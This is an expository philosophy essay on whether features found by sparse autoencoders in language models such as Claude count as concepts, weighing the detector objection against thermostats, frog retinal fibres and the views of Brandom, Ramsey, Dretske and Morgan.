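# The detector objection to treating neural network features as concepts

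## Thermostats, frogs and network features

Interpretability researchers try to work out how artificial neural networks, the trained systems behind language models such as Claude and ChatGPT, arrive at their outputs. They find patterns of internal activity that appear when the input involves one particular thing or property, such as a bridge in San Francisco or a bug in a piece of code. They call such a pattern a feature, and often call it a concept too. According to the detector objection, responding reliably to something is not enough to make a pattern a concept. A thermostat responds reliably to temperature, and a cell in a frog's eye responds reliably to small dark moving objects, yet hardly anyone would say that either has a concept of what it responds to.

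Some philosophers answer that a network has learned to use its features, which makes them more than detectors. Others think learned use isn't enough, because having a concept also requires other abilities, such as combining it freely with other concepts. To follow the argument, readers need to know how the two standard examples, the thermostat and the frog, work as detectors, what a feature is, and what people ordinarily expect of a concept.

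### Two detectors

An old-fashioned household thermostat uses a bimetallic strip, which is two thin layers of different metals bonded face to face. Different metals expand at different rates as they warm. The change in length is ΔL = αL₀ΔT, where L₀ is the starting length, ΔT the change in temperature and α a constant for the metal. UC Santa Barbara's *Bimetallic strip*, a physics demonstration page, gives α as 18 to 19 millionths per degree Celsius for brass and about 11 to 12.5 for steel. If a ten-centimetre strip of brass and steel warms by ten degrees, the brass grows by roughly 19 thousandths of a millimetre and the steel by roughly 12. Because the layers cannot slide past each other, the strip bends, and its free end moves much further than either layer has grown.

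In the thermostat, the strip forms a coil. One end connects to a power source and to the dial that sets the desired temperature. The other end sits near an electrical contact that leads to the furnace. When the house cools far enough below the set temperature, the free end touches the contact, closing the circuit and starting the furnace. When the house warms up again, the end pulls away and the furnace stops. A short wire under the coil heats it gently while the furnace runs, so that the furnace shuts off slightly early and the house does not get too warm. The bend in the strip varies with temperature and also switches the furnace on and off.

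A frog's eye contains detectors far more selective than a thermostat. Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues (1959), in *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*, started from how frogs feed. A frog will starve to death surrounded by food that does not move, but it will leap at anything that is the size of an insect or worm and moves like one, including a dangled piece of meat. Earlier physiologists had probed the frog's retina with small spots of light and sorted its output cells by whether they fired when the spot came on, went off, or both. Lettvin and his colleagues suspected that spots of light were a poor stimulus. If the eye picks out patterns that matter to a frog, experimenters should show it those patterns.

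The experimenters opened a small flap of bone in the frog's skull, inserted a fine metal electrode into the optic nerve or the part of the brain where the nerve ends, and recorded impulses from the nerve's fibres. A grey aluminium hemisphere, fourteen inches across, stood in front of the eye. Magnets held small objects to its inner surface, and the experimenters moved the objects with a larger magnet on the outside.

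The fibres fell into four main groups. One group responded to sharp edges, moving or still, another to moving edges only, and another to a dimming of the light. The remaining group, the "net convexity detectors", is the one used in the detector objection. Such a fibre fires when a small dark object, three degrees of visual angle or less, enters its patch of the visual field, and it keeps firing if the object stops there. After a tenth of a second of darkness, the firing stops and does not resume, even though the object has not moved. The fibre does not respond to straight edges. When the experimenters moved a dark square, eight degrees on a side, through a field about seven degrees wide, they recorded a good response if a corner led and none if an edge led. Jerky movement worked better than smooth movement. Objects lighter than the background had almost no effect unless they cast a slight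 shadow.

In one trial, the experimenters used a large colour photograph of flowers and grass from a frog's-eye view. The fibre did not respond when they waved the photograph in front of the eye. It fired strongly when they moved a fly-sized object across the photograph, but did not respond when they fixed the object to the photograph and moved the two together.

Lettvin and colleagues named each group of fibres after the quality that excited it most. They admitted they were tempted to call the convexity detectors "bug perceivers", and ended by asking, "Could one better describe a system for detecting an accessible bug?" But the fibres were less selective than that name suggests. A black disk on a magnet excited them as well as a bug did, and some also responded to edges with only a very slight curve. Philosophers still argue about whether the firing stands for bugs, food, small dark moving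 spots or nothing at all. Lettvin and colleagues were more guarded in the summary at the head of the original printing, where they wrote that "our interpretation applies only to the frog".

### What a feature is

A language model processes text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. At each layer, or stage of processing, the model's internal state for a token is a long list of numbers. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, points out that the individual numbers have no clear meaning, because the model uses many of them to register any one thing and reuses each of them for many different things.

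Just as three numbers specify a point in a room, several thousand numbers specify a point in a space of several thousand dimensions. Most work on features assumes the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that the things a model represents about its input correspond to directions in that space. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) uses the example of furriness. If the model's state lies far along the furriness direction, the model represents its input as strongly involving something furry.

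Suppose a toy model's state consists of three numbers, and its furriness direction is (0.6, 0, 0.8), a vector of length one. A sentence about a kitten puts the model in the state (2, 1, 2). Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results gives the state's projection, which is how far it extends along the furriness direction: 0.6 × 2 + 0 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.8. A sentence about a tax return produces the state (−1, 5, 0.5). Its largest entry, 5, is multiplied by 0, so the projection is only −0.6 + 0 + 0.4 = −0.2. The kitten sentence scores high on furriness and the tax return sentence does not, even though no single entry in the state represents furriness.

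A high score does not always mean a large amount of the property. Unlike furriness, being the Golden Gate Bridge does not come in degrees, so in such cases Beckmann and Queloz interpret the score as how strongly the input evokes the thing.

Models seem to have many more features than there are numbers in the list. This is possible because a space of many dimensions contains an enormous number of directions that are almost at right angles to one another. These directions interfere a little, so a strong score along one slightly changes the scores along others. Researchers call this superposition. Beckmann and Queloz treat it as a useful working hypothesis that may turn out to be false. If it is right, nobody can find the features by inspecting the numbers one at a time.

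Hence the sparse autoencoder, a separate network that researchers train on recordings of the model's activity. It has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns the model's state x into a much longer list of feature activations, one for each feature i:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Here eᵢ is a list of learned weights, the dot stands for the same multiplying and adding as before, bᵢ is a learned offset, and ReLU replaces any negative result with zero. If the weights are the furriness direction and the offset is −0.5, the kitten sentence gets an activation of 2.3, while the tax return comes out at −0.7 and so gets zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild the original state from the features that are active:

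x̂ = c + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

In this formula c is a fixed list of numbers and dᵢ is the direction that feature i contributes. Training adjusts the weights of both parts to make the following quantity as small as possible, on average, over a great many inputs:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

The squared term penalizes errors in reconstructing the state. The sum penalizes activity, which pushes the autoencoder to use few features at a time, and λ sets the balance between the two penalties. Nobody specifies in advance which features the autoencoder should learn.

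Each feature thus has two sets of weights, eᵢ for reading it from the model's activity and dᵢ for writing it back, and training doesn't force them to be the same. Researchers normally mean dᵢ when they refer to a feature's direction. The kitten example is a simplification because it uses one arrow for both reading and writing.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model that Anthropic had released that March. They trained three autoencoders, with about one million, four million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a given token, and the reconstruction accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variance in the model's activity. About 65 per cent of the features in the largest autoencoder never fired over a sample of ten million tokens.

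The resulting list of features is an incomplete inventory of what the model registers. Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60 per cent of them. How finely the features divide a subject also depends on the size of the autoencoder. The smallest had one San Francisco feature, the middle one had two and the largest had eleven. Beckmann and Queloz also mention a worry in the literature that some features may be statistical artefacts that the model does not use.

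Features come out of the autoencoder without names. To name one, researchers collect the texts that activate it most strongly and look for what they have in common, which is close to what Lettvin's group did with disks and photographs. Researchers named one of the 34 million features "the Golden Gate Bridge feature" this way.

### Steering and ablation

A name chosen this way describes only what activates the feature. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that a feature could, in principle, respond consistently to something and have no function. To test whether the model used its features, they changed them while it was running.

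To steer the model, the researchers split its state x into the part that the autoencoder rebuilds and the remainder that it misses. In the rebuilt part, they clamp one feature, meaning they hold its activation at a chosen value v. They then add back the unchanged remainder and let the later layers continue from the altered state. This adds (v − fᵢ(x)) dᵢ to x. In the toy model, with the same arrow serving as dᵢ, clamping furriness to 10 adds 7.7 × (0.6, 0, 0.8) to the kitten state, which changes it from (2, 1, 2) to (6.62, 1, 8.16).

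Templeton and colleagues made this change at every token. They typically clamped the feature to between −10 and 10 times its highest activation on the autoencoder's training data, although the encoder never produces negative activations itself. Interesting effects usually required values outside the feature's normal range. At extreme values, such as a hundred times the maximum, the model tended to repeat one token indefinitely.

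In ablation, the researchers instead set an active feature to zero at a particular token and compare the model's output with what it would otherwise have been. In the toy model, ablating furriness subtracts 2.3 × (0.6, 0, 0.8) from the kitten state, leaving (0.62, 1, 0.16). In one test, John said he wanted to be alone, and the prompt ended with "John feels". Templeton and colleagues measured how much each active feature increased the likelihood of "sad" relative to "happy" as the next word. The two largest effects came from a feature for wanting to be alone and a feature for sadness. Because each ablation requires a fresh run of the model, they often first estimated the effects with attribution, a linear approximation that needs less computation, and ablated only the promising candidates.

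Steering forces a feature to activate, which shows what effects it can have on a model's output. Ablating a feature that was active without intervention shows how it contributed to a particular output. Pressing a thermostat's strip against the contact in a warm house is like steering, because it turns the heating on when the temperature would not. Holding the strip away from the contact in a cold house is like ablation.

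### Representing a thing and having a concept of it

People expect someone who has a concept to have several abilities. Someone with the concept of a bird can sort birds from other things. She can also draw on what she knows about them. *Concepts* (Shea, 2024) gives the example of inferring that something may well fly off because it is a bird. When she learns that birds have feathers, she can use that knowledge the next time she thinks about them. She can misapply the concept, for example by taking a bat for a bird at dusk, and can discover and correct the mistake. She can also think about birds when she can't see any, such as while planning a trip to see some. Theories of concepts disagree about which of these abilities are essential and what explains them, but most would have to account for all of them. The thermostat's strip and the frog's fibre do a kind of sorting but show no sign of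 the other abilities.

Some of the disagreement over features comes from the word "concept". According to Shea, when researchers who study animals ask about concepts, they often mean only whether behaviour generalises across a category, whereas philosophers and many psychologists keep the word for representations that can figure in thinking. When Anthropic announced that it had identified how "millions of concepts are represented" inside Claude Sonnet, its evidence fitted the looser sense better than the strict one.

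Two questions about features need separate answers. The first is whether a feature represents anything, such as whether it is about the bridge at all. Even a very specific correlation with the bridge does not settle this, since wet pavement correlates with rain without being about rain. Beckmann and Queloz explain, on the sceptic's behalf, that any model that learns to predict the products of a complicated process will have internal variables that correlate with variables in that process, because efficient compression requires it.

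The other question, whether the feature is a concept or underlies one, stays open even if the feature represents something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nonconceptual Mental Content* (2003) describes the idea that a mental state can represent the world even if its bearer lacks the concepts needed to specify what it represents. The usual candidates are perceptual experiences, the early stages of visual processing, and the states of infants and many animals. For example, English speakers hear a sharp difference between the sounds /r/ and /l/, but, as Shea notes, this does not require a representation of either sound that they could use in deliberate thought.

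Lacking concepts is not evidence of representation, either. *Content, illusion, partition* argues that a refrigerator's lack of conceptual capacities does not give its states nonconceptual content, since those states are physical and not mental.

The detector objection can therefore take a stronger or a weaker form. One critic may hold that a feature, like the bend in a metal strip, represents nothing. Another may grant that the feature represents the bridge, and even that the frog's fibre represents bugs, but deny that either is a concept. Evidence that a feature is about the bridge would refute the first critic but not the second. On any of these views, a concept would belong to the whole system, whether network, frog or person, and the feature would at most be the part that lets the system have it.

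## The view that features are only detectors

Set out in steps, the detector objection runs as follows.

1. Researchers call a feature a concept of some thing because it fires reliably when the thing is present and seldom fires otherwise.
2. A thermostat's metal strip and a frog's convexity fibre also respond reliably and selectively to something.
3. Responding in this way does not give the thermostat or the frog a concept of that thing.
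4. So reliable, selective firing is not enough to give a network a concept.

The argument is valid and needs only one good counterexample. Someone who thinks frogs have a rudimentary concept of food may reject the third step for the frog, but would still have to address the thermostat.

A defender of features might object to the second step because a good feature is far more selective than a thermostat. The Golden Gate Bridge feature fires for photographs of the bridge and for descriptions of it in several languages, while anything that warms a thermostat's strip will bend it. But poor selectivity does not seem to be why the thermostat lacks a concept. An antibody binds to one kind of molecule and almost nothing else in the body, and nobody thinks it has a concept of that molecule.

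The argument's first step is accurate for most features but not all. Researchers steer or ablate only some of the features they name. For the Golden Gate Bridge feature, the evidence includes its effects on what the model writes, and the argument does not cover those effects.

### A weak conclusion and a strong one

The fourth step establishes only that firing is not enough to make a feature a concept. It does not support the much stronger claim that features are nothing more than detectors. A birdwatcher also responds reliably and selectively to birds, and a camera with bird-recognition software might identify them as accurately as she does. She has a concept of birds, though most people agree that the camera does not. Her matching the camera's accuracy is not evidence that she lacks the concept, and a feature's resemblance to a thermostat is likewise not evidence that the network lacks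 one.

A unit's responses do little to show whether it is only a detector. Morgan (2013), in *Representations gone mental*, describes a 1988 experiment in which Lehky and Sejnowski trained a neural network to work out an object's shape from patterns of shading. Some of its units responded much like the cells in the visual cortex that physiologists call edge detectors and line detectors. When Lehky and Sejnowski analysed what these units did for the rest of the network, they concluded that the units were extracting information about curvature. A name based on the responses would have been wrong, but the units did have a role in the network, which only an analysis of the later processing could reveal.

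To reach the strong conclusion, a critic would also have to show that what features do besides detecting falls short of what a concept requires. This takes an account of those requirements and evidence that features do not meet them. Tests of when a feature fires cannot provide that evidence, because they do not measure what happens afterwards.

A critic who holds that features do not even represent anything has more to prove. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, proposes four conditions that are jointly sufficient for an internal state R of a system S to represent something, z:

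- R carries information about z.
- S can exploit that information.
- Exploiting it enables S's robust z-related behaviour, meaning behaviour that survives small changes in the circumstances.
- R plays a causal part in the mechanism that produces this behaviour.

Yetman illustrates them with a street map of Toronto. The map carries information about the streets, and a visitor can exploit that information by using the map to decide where to turn. If she could only use the map to soak up spilled milk, it would still carry the information, but she could not exploit it. Yetman does not claim that every representation must meet all four conditions, and takes no position on whether a language model's representations amount to concepts.

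Evidence that a feature fires at the right times is relevant only to the first of the four conditions. A critic who accepts the conditions must therefore show that features fail one of the other three, and a critic who rejects them must explain what a state that met all four would still lack.

### Why correlation comes cheap

The sceptic's argument in Beckmann and Queloz, that such correlations come with successful prediction, also supports the weak conclusion.

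Suppose a source of text picks San Francisco or London with equal probability and writes a paragraph that makes the city obvious. If it picked San Francisco, the last word is "bridge" nine times in ten and "bus" the rest of the time. For London the proportions are the other way round. A model that ignores the city can do no better than give each word a probability of one half, which leaves one bit of uncertainty about the last word. A model that takes the city into account faces less:

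−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits

Because training reduces prediction error, it pushes the model to take the city into account. If the model predicts differently for the two cities, its internal state must also differ, because its predictions depend on that state. Something inside the model therefore correlates with the city, however the model works.

Yetman measures this kind of correlation as mutual information, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

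I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Here H(X) is the uncertainty about X, and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once Y is known. In the example, the uncertainty about the city starts at one bit and falls to zero once the model's state is known, so the mutual information is one bit, the maximum possible. But a printed table listing every paragraph the source could write, each with the odds for its last word, would give the same mutual information, because anyone who knew which row a reader had looked up would know the city.

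Mutual information has two other properties that make it a poor test of representation. It is symmetrical, as Yetman points out, so the bridge carries as much information about the feature as the feature does about the bridge. If carrying information were enough for representation, the bridge would represent the feature. Information is also everywhere. The map of Toronto carries information about the ink the printers had, but it does not represent the ink supply.

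But the argument does not make every discovery about features trivial. It implies that something in the model's state correlates with the city, but not that a single feature does so across languages and in pictures. A model could have predicted well with separate variables for English descriptions, Japanese descriptions and photographs of the Golden Gate Bridge. Researchers had to examine Claude to find out that it had one feature for all of them.

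The reason for the correlation also matters. The variable in the toy model correlates with the city because tracking the city improves the model's predictions, whereas pavement gets wet in the rain whether or not anyone uses it to learn about the weather. Beckmann and Queloz similarly reply to the sceptic that the model learns to distinguish its inputs in order to predict what comes next, so the features that distinguish inputs should also help it choose between outputs.

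Their reply gives a reason to expect that the model uses some variable of this kind, but it does not show that the model uses the particular direction an autoencoder found. Many directions in the same state may correlate with the city while the prediction depends on only a few of them. Researchers need interventions such as steering and ablation to determine which ones the prediction depends on.

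### Parrots and rusting iron

The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars gave an influential account of what something lacks when it merely responds reliably to its surroundings, and Robert Brandom later developed it. Brandom's *Semantic Inferentialism and Logical Expressivism* compares a thermostat that turns on the furnace when the temperature drops to 60 degrees, a parrot that has learned to say "That's red" when it sees something red, and a person who reports that something is red. All three sort their surroundings into kinds by responding to some things and not to others. A lump of iron does this too, since it rusts in some environments and not in others, so if such sorting were enough for having a concept, iron would have one.

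Brandom agrees that the person is aware of what she is reporting and the parrot is not, but he finds this uninformative, because "aware" here just means that she understands her response, and understanding is what needs explaining. Sellars's explanation is that a response has conceptual content if it has a role in making claims and in giving and asking for reasons. Someone who understands "red" knows, at least in practice, that a scarlet thing is red, that a red thing is coloured, and that nothing can be red and green all over. Philosophers call this network of implications and exclusions inferential articulation. The parrot's "That's red" has no such connections to anything else the parrot says or does.

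The inferences need not involve formal logic. From "Pittsburgh is to the west of Princeton" we can conclude that Princeton is to the east of Pittsburgh, and from a flash of lightning that thunder will follow. Sellars called such inferences material, because the meanings of "west", "east", "lightning" and "thunder" make them good. Someone can master them without knowing any logical vocabulary.

It follows that a creature needs many concepts in order to have any, because grasping "red" means grasping some of its relations to other concepts. Nor can anyone have a concept that only serves to report what is in front of them, unless they can use other concepts to draw conclusions. Brandom still describes reliable response as necessary for knowledge gained by observation, but far from sufficient, since thermostats and land mines respond reliably too.

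To satisfy Brandom, a feature that fires when a text mentions something red would have to do more than fire at the right times. For example, a description of something scarlet should lead the model to treat the thing as red, and treating it as red should make the model likely to call it coloured and unlikely to call it green. Tests of when the feature fires do not check for these connections. A network is at least better placed than the parrot to have them, because it may have millions of other features that this one can interact with, while the parrot's one trained response is not connected to any others.

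The ablation experiment in which John wanted to be alone is slight evidence of such interaction, because the feature for that wish made "sad" more likely as the next word. This could be a step from a premise to a conclusion or a learned association between words that often occur together. Sellars faced the same difficulty with material inferences in general, and he considered and rejected the view that they are merely "activated associations which mimic inference", as Brandom quotes him. Telling the two apart in a network would require evidence that the model treats the step as right or wrong, for instance by dropping it when the text adds that John wants to be alone only because he is concentrating.

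Brandom's condition may be too demanding, because it seems to rule out animals and babies. Neither a dog nor a ten-month-old baby makes claims or gives reasons. Brandom accepts a sharp division between sentience, which we share with many animals, and sapience, which distinguishes someone who observes that a thing is red from a parrot that merely responds to red. But a dog that runs to the front door when it hears someone lift its lead from the hook seems to have drawn a conclusion. And the parrot example shows only that this parrot does not understand the English word "red", which leaves open whether parrots have concepts of fruit, rivals or nests.

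Inferentialists can reply that some animals have social practices rich enough to count as undertaking commitments and holding one another to them. Or they can relax the condition, so that a creature only needs to move between states in ways that fit what those states are about, even if it never makes a claim. Dogs might meet the relaxed condition, but so might a network, depending on how its features affect one another.

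A critic who uses the parrot against features therefore has to choose between the strict and relaxed versions of the condition. The strict version excludes features, but it also denies concepts to children who cannot yet talk. It may not even exclude whole language models, since they make claims and give reasons when asked. On the relaxed version, whether features qualify depends on experiments, so the comparison with the parrot cannot settle the question.

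### Ramsey's job description

Brandom's argument is about concepts and leaves open whether a feature represents anything in a more modest sense. The philosopher William Ramsey has questioned even that. He was a graduate student in San Diego in the mid-1980s, when researchers there were building some of the first influential neural network models of the mind. In *Representation Reconsidered*, Ramsey (2007) recalls asking how the nodes inside these networks were supposed to function as representations, and often getting a shrug and the reply "what else could they be doing?"

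Ramsey thinks the burden of proof lies with anyone who says that an internal state is a representation. They should explain how it functions as one within the system, which he calls the job description challenge. Morgan illustrates the challenge with an imaginary physiologist who claims that kidneys use representations to filter blood. Her account of the kidney's tubules and hormones may be excellent, but a listener could fairly ask why anything she describes counts as a representation.

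As Morgan reconstructs it, the job has three main requirements, drawn from how people ordinarily think about beliefs, maps and words. The state must be about something. It must be able to misrepresent, as a map can show a street that does not exist. And what it is about must be relevant to what it causes. For example, someone who mistakes a stranger for a friend greets him warmly, but would have acted differently had she taken him for an enemy. Maps and words meet these requirements because people interpret them. Nobody inside a brain or a network interprets its states, so a scientific theory has to explain in mechanical terms how a state could meet the requirements.

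Ramsey calls a state a "receptor" if scientists count it as a representation because certain conditions reliably cause it. The frog's convexity fibres and the cells in the visual cortex that respond to edges are receptors. Akagi notes in *Representation Re-construed* that Ramsey's examples include the mechanism by which a Venus flytrap detects prey. Ramsey argues that receptors do not meet the challenge and are better described as "relay circuits or causal mediators". He thinks scientists could explain things just as well without saying that such states carry information or have content.

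An automatic tap illustrates the argument. Its infrared sensor turns on the water when it detects hands. The sensor does the same job as the handle on an ordinary tap, and nobody thinks that a handle represents hands, although one could say that the automatic tap recognises them.

One response, which goes back to Fred Dretske, is that a state represents what it detects if evolution or learning gave it its role because it detects that thing. Ramsey replies that a system can use a reliable response without using it as a representation. Suppose someone plants a tree where its shadow will fall on a bench on summer afternoons. She relies on the way the shadow depends on the sun's position, and chose the spot for that reason, but she uses the shadow only for shade. It therefore doesn't represent the sun's position for her, as it would if she used it to tell the time.

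Words about the Golden Gate Bridge put the model into a state that extends far along a certain direction, which is called the Golden Gate Bridge feature. Later layers turn that state into higher probabilities for certain words. An engineer could describe this mechanism using a serial number instead of the feature's name, without ever mentioning a bridge. If Ramsey is right about receptors, adding that the feature represents the bridge would explain nothing more.

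A good reply is that the engineer's account may be complete for any one input, but she would need separate accounts for an English description, a Japanese one and a photograph, and none of them would explain why all three lead to text about the same bridge. Yetman makes the general point with a squirrel that reaches a bird feeder by whatever route is open. If we describe only its nerves and muscles, we need a different account for every route, but a single account covers them all if we say that the squirrel represents the feeder's location.

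This reply seems to work for thermostats too. A thermostat keeps a house's temperature steady despite draughts, sunshine and heat from an oven, and the simplest explanation is that its strip tracks the temperature. The strip carries information that the thermostat uses, and it helps produce fairly robust behaviour, so it appears to meet Yetman's four conditions. Anyone who relies on those conditions to show that features represent things may have to say that thermostats do too, and representation would then not distinguish features from thermostats.

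### Morgan's reply to Ramsey

Morgan finds a gap in Ramsey's argument much like the one between the weak and strong forms of the detector objection. Even if all of Ramsey's premises are true, they show only that responding reliably and helping control behaviour are not enough to make a receptor a representation. Something else about it might. For example, fruit flies have temperature-sensitive neurons that help them avoid extreme heat. The fly uses these neurons to stay cool, as the gardener uses her tree, but they could also inform it about where the heat is. In the same way, a person who checks the forecast to decide whether to take an umbrella still learns about the weather.

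Morgan's more ambitious argument targets structural representations, which work like maps or scale models and which Ramsey accepts as representations. Ramsey's example is a toy car with an S-shaped groove inside it. As the car moves, a rudder follows the groove and turns the wheels, so that the car follows an S-shaped road. The groove has the same shape as the road, and Ramsey accepts that it stands in for the road even though the car has no mind.

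Morgan thinks the best account of structural representations comes from the psychologist Randy Gallistel. On this account, one system represents another if it mirrors relations within the other, if causal influence from the other keeps the two synchronised, and if it guides behaviour towards the other. A thermostat's strip bends further in a warmer room, so the order of the bends matches the order of the temperatures, and the bend measures temperature just as a thermometer reading does. Even a detector with two states mirrors a difference between two conditions. A car's oil light, for example, still measures something, though it distinguishes fewer levels than a fuel gauge. Morgan concludes that receptors and structural representations are the same thing. If the groove passes Ramsey's test, so do receptors that guide behaviour.

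Animal body clocks, for example, run on a cycle of about 24 hours, daylight keeps them in time, and they regulate behaviour that has to fit the day. Gallistel counts them as structural representations, and Dretske counts them as representations on his detector-based theory. A Somalian cavefish that has lived without sunlight for millions of years has a clock with a 47-hour cycle, which still regulates its metabolism but no longer responds to day and night. Morgan notes that this clock meets neither Gallistel's conditions nor Dretske's.

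Large networks may meet Ramsey's standard more obviously. Morgan cites research on networks that learn to sort things into categories. In these networks, patterns for similar categories lie close together and patterns for dissimilar ones lie far apart. If a language model's features are arranged similarly, together they resemble a map, even if each one looks like a mere receptor on its own.

Ramsey's test also excludes many states that neuroscientists routinely call representations, including activity in cells that respond to faces, to edges or to an animal's location. Some readers will conclude that the test is too strict. Ramsey believes instead that the science has drifted back towards a kind of behaviourism while keeping the vocabulary of representation. He does not conclude that the theories are false, and he leaves open whether the brain uses representations at all.

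Scientists' use of the word "representation" may deserve limited weight, especially in machine learning. Yetman agrees with Ramsey's later complaint that machine learning researchers apply the word to almost anything that lies causally between a network's input and its output. The fact that they call features representations is therefore weak evidence that features are representations.

Philosophers still disagree about where to draw the line between detectors and representations. Marc Artiga argues that detectors in animals, plants and bacteria, including the hairs that trigger a Venus flytrap, are representations. Ward (2026) extends Ramsey's challenge to states that direct what a system does, such as motor commands, and argues that calling them representations helps explain how a system reaches the same outcome under changing conditions. Ward's proposal could apply to features that mainly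 influence what a model writes next, since they may be more like instructions than reports.

Answering Ramsey's objection would not be enough to show that features are concepts. Plants, like animals, have daily clocks, built partly from the same kinds of molecules, and by Gallistel's conditions these clocks represent the time of day. Morgan (2018) argues similarly in *Mindless accuracy* that plants have states that can be accurate or inaccurate, so having such states does not show that something has a mind. In the earlier paper, Morgan observes that the strongest reasons for believing in mental representations come from abilities that involve thinking about something absent, such as remembering a past event or planning next year's holiday. A state that works only while its object is acting on it, like the groove in the toy car, does not explain those abilities, even if it counts as a representation.

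## The view that learned use makes the difference

A thermostat's strip and a network's feature both respond reliably to something, but an engineer decided what the strip would switch on, whereas the network acquired its features and their effects through training. Many philosophers think that a history of this sort can turn a detector into a representation, and some think it can yield a concept. Fred Dretske, whose theory Ramsey attacked with the example of the tree and its shadow, gave the best-known version of this view. He agreed that reliable response is not enough. He thought a detector must also have a function, and must have acquired that function because of what it detects.

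### How a detector gets a job

In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske considers a state C inside a system, a condition F in the system's surroundings, and a movement or other output M. C becomes a representation of F when three things are true:

1. C indicates F, meaning that in the system's usual surroundings C occurs only when F obtains.
2. C causes M.
3. C came to cause M because it indicates F.

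Suppose a young blue jay eats a monarch butterfly, which contains poison from the plants it fed on as a caterpillar. The jay vomits, and afterwards it turns away from orange and black wings. Here C is whatever happens in the jay's brain at the sight of such wings, F is the presence of a poisonous butterfly, and M is turning away. C also occurred before the bad meal, but it did not cause M. It does now because it occurred together with poison in this jay's experience. If butterflies with such wings had been harmless, the jay would have kept eating them.

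Dretske separates two questions about the jay's behaviour. The first is why it turned away at that moment, which it did because a monarch landed nearby and set off C. The second is why C makes the jay turn away rather than attack, and we can't answer that without mentioning what C indicates. Dretske calls the butterfly's landing a triggering cause and the earlier history a structuring cause. The distinction gives him a reply to anyone who thinks an engineer could explain a network completely while identifying its features only by serial number. Her account would explain how a feature raises the probability of certain words, but not why the network has that connection rather than another.

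Having a function also makes error possible. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein 2024) explains that, on Dretske's strict definition, a state carries the information that something is so only if the probability that it is so, given the state and certain background conditions, is one. A state therefore cannot carry false information, but it can fail to do what it is supposed to do, as a fuel gauge does when it sticks at full. Once C has the function of indicating poisonous butterflies, a harmless butterfly with similar wings can cause C to misrepresent it as poisonous.

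### The thermostat, the frog and the network

The thermostat meets all three conditions. The strip's bend indicates that the house is too cold, the bend starts the furnace, and an engineer connected the strip to the furnace because the bend indicates this. Dretske accepts that the strip's function is to indicate temperature, but that function depends on the engineer's purposes. Dretske wanted to know how a state could represent something without getting its function from anyone's purposes.

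A frog's convexity fibres fire at small dark moving objects and help to trigger a snap of the tongue. Ancestors with this wiring presumably ate better than those without it, so natural selection gave the firing a function without any designer. But Dretske denies that what the fibres indicate explains why their firing leads a particular frog to snap. The frog's genes built the connection, and would have built it even if every small moving thing in its own pond had been inedible. In Dretske's view, selection explains why so many frogs have this wiring but not how any one frog came to have it, just as auditions explain why an orchestra consists of good players but not how any of them learned to play.

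Some philosophers find this too hasty, since the frog has these genes partly because they helped its ancestors eat. Dretske still gave learning a special place. In *Naturalizing the Mind* (1995), he traced the functions of sensory experience to evolution and those of conceptual thought to individual learning.

To see how a trained network compares, take the source of text from the previous section, in which paragraphs about San Francisco end in "bridge" nine times in ten and in "bus" otherwise, while for London the proportions are reversed. Let a feature f be 1 for San Francisco and 0 for London. A weight w connects it to the model's output, and the model gives "bridge" the probability

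p = 1 / (1 + e^−(wf + b))

where b is an adjustable offset. Gradient descent, the standard method of training, changes every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the last prediction error. With the usual measure of error, the change in w is

Δw = η(y − p)f

where η is a small step size and y is 1 if the last word was "bridge" and 0 if it was "bus". If w and b start at zero, p is one half. A San Francisco paragraph that ends in "bridge" then raises w by 0.5η, and one that ends in "bus" lowers it by the same amount. Since "bridge" comes up nine times in ten, the average change is 0.9 × 0.5η − 0.1 × 0.5η = 0.4η. London paragraphs leave w alone because f is zero. As training continues, w settles at about 4.4 and b at about −2.2, which gives "bridge" a probability of 0.9 for San Francisco and 0.1 for London.

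Suppose instead that the feature had come on at random in half the paragraphs about each city. The San Francisco paragraphs would have pushed w up as much as the London ones pushed it down, so w would have stayed near zero. The feature therefore affects the output because it indicates the city, as Dretske requires, and nobody had to pick out the feature and connect it.

In one respect the network goes beyond his scheme. The jay could already see orange and black wings before it learned to avoid them, whereas a network starts with random weights and has to develop its indicators as well. If the feature is computed from earlier activity x by a list of weights r, so that f = r · x, gradient descent changes those weights by

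Δr = η(y − p)wx

Because w appears in this formula, training adjusts what the feature responds to only to the extent that the feature affects the output. Beckmann and Queloz claim that a model learns only distinctions that improve its predictions. That is probably too strong, since a useful set of weights can have useless by-products.

### Whether training is more like learning or evolution

Goldstein and Levinstein compare training to natural selection. Weights that reduce prediction error tend to persist, as traits that increase fitness do. They note that mutations are random, while gradient descent moves the weights towards lower error. They do not think this difference matters, because both processes have a direction, which gives a basis for distinguishing normal from abnormal functioning.

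Dretske, however, does think it matters how the process works, and on this point his view favours the network. Natural selection chooses among individuals, whereas gradient descent changes the connections of a single network according to how its own features correlated with the words that followed. In this respect training resembles the jay's learning.

In other respects, training resembles the frog's evolution. A company usually finishes training a model before releasing it, then runs many copies with the same fixed weights. During a conversation, a copy can take account of what the user has written, but its weights don't change, so like the frog, it can't rewire itself if a feature misfires.

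Whether training counts as individual learning therefore depends on what the individual is. The model exists through both training and use, so if it is the individual, it learned during training. But if the individual is a single running copy, training happened before it existed. Dretske did not have to choose, because a jay has one body from hatching to death. Counting the model as the individual seems more natural, since each copy contains the same numbers that training produced, while a frog grows its connections anew from inherited genes. Still, it would be odd if whether a system has concepts depended on how we count copies of it.

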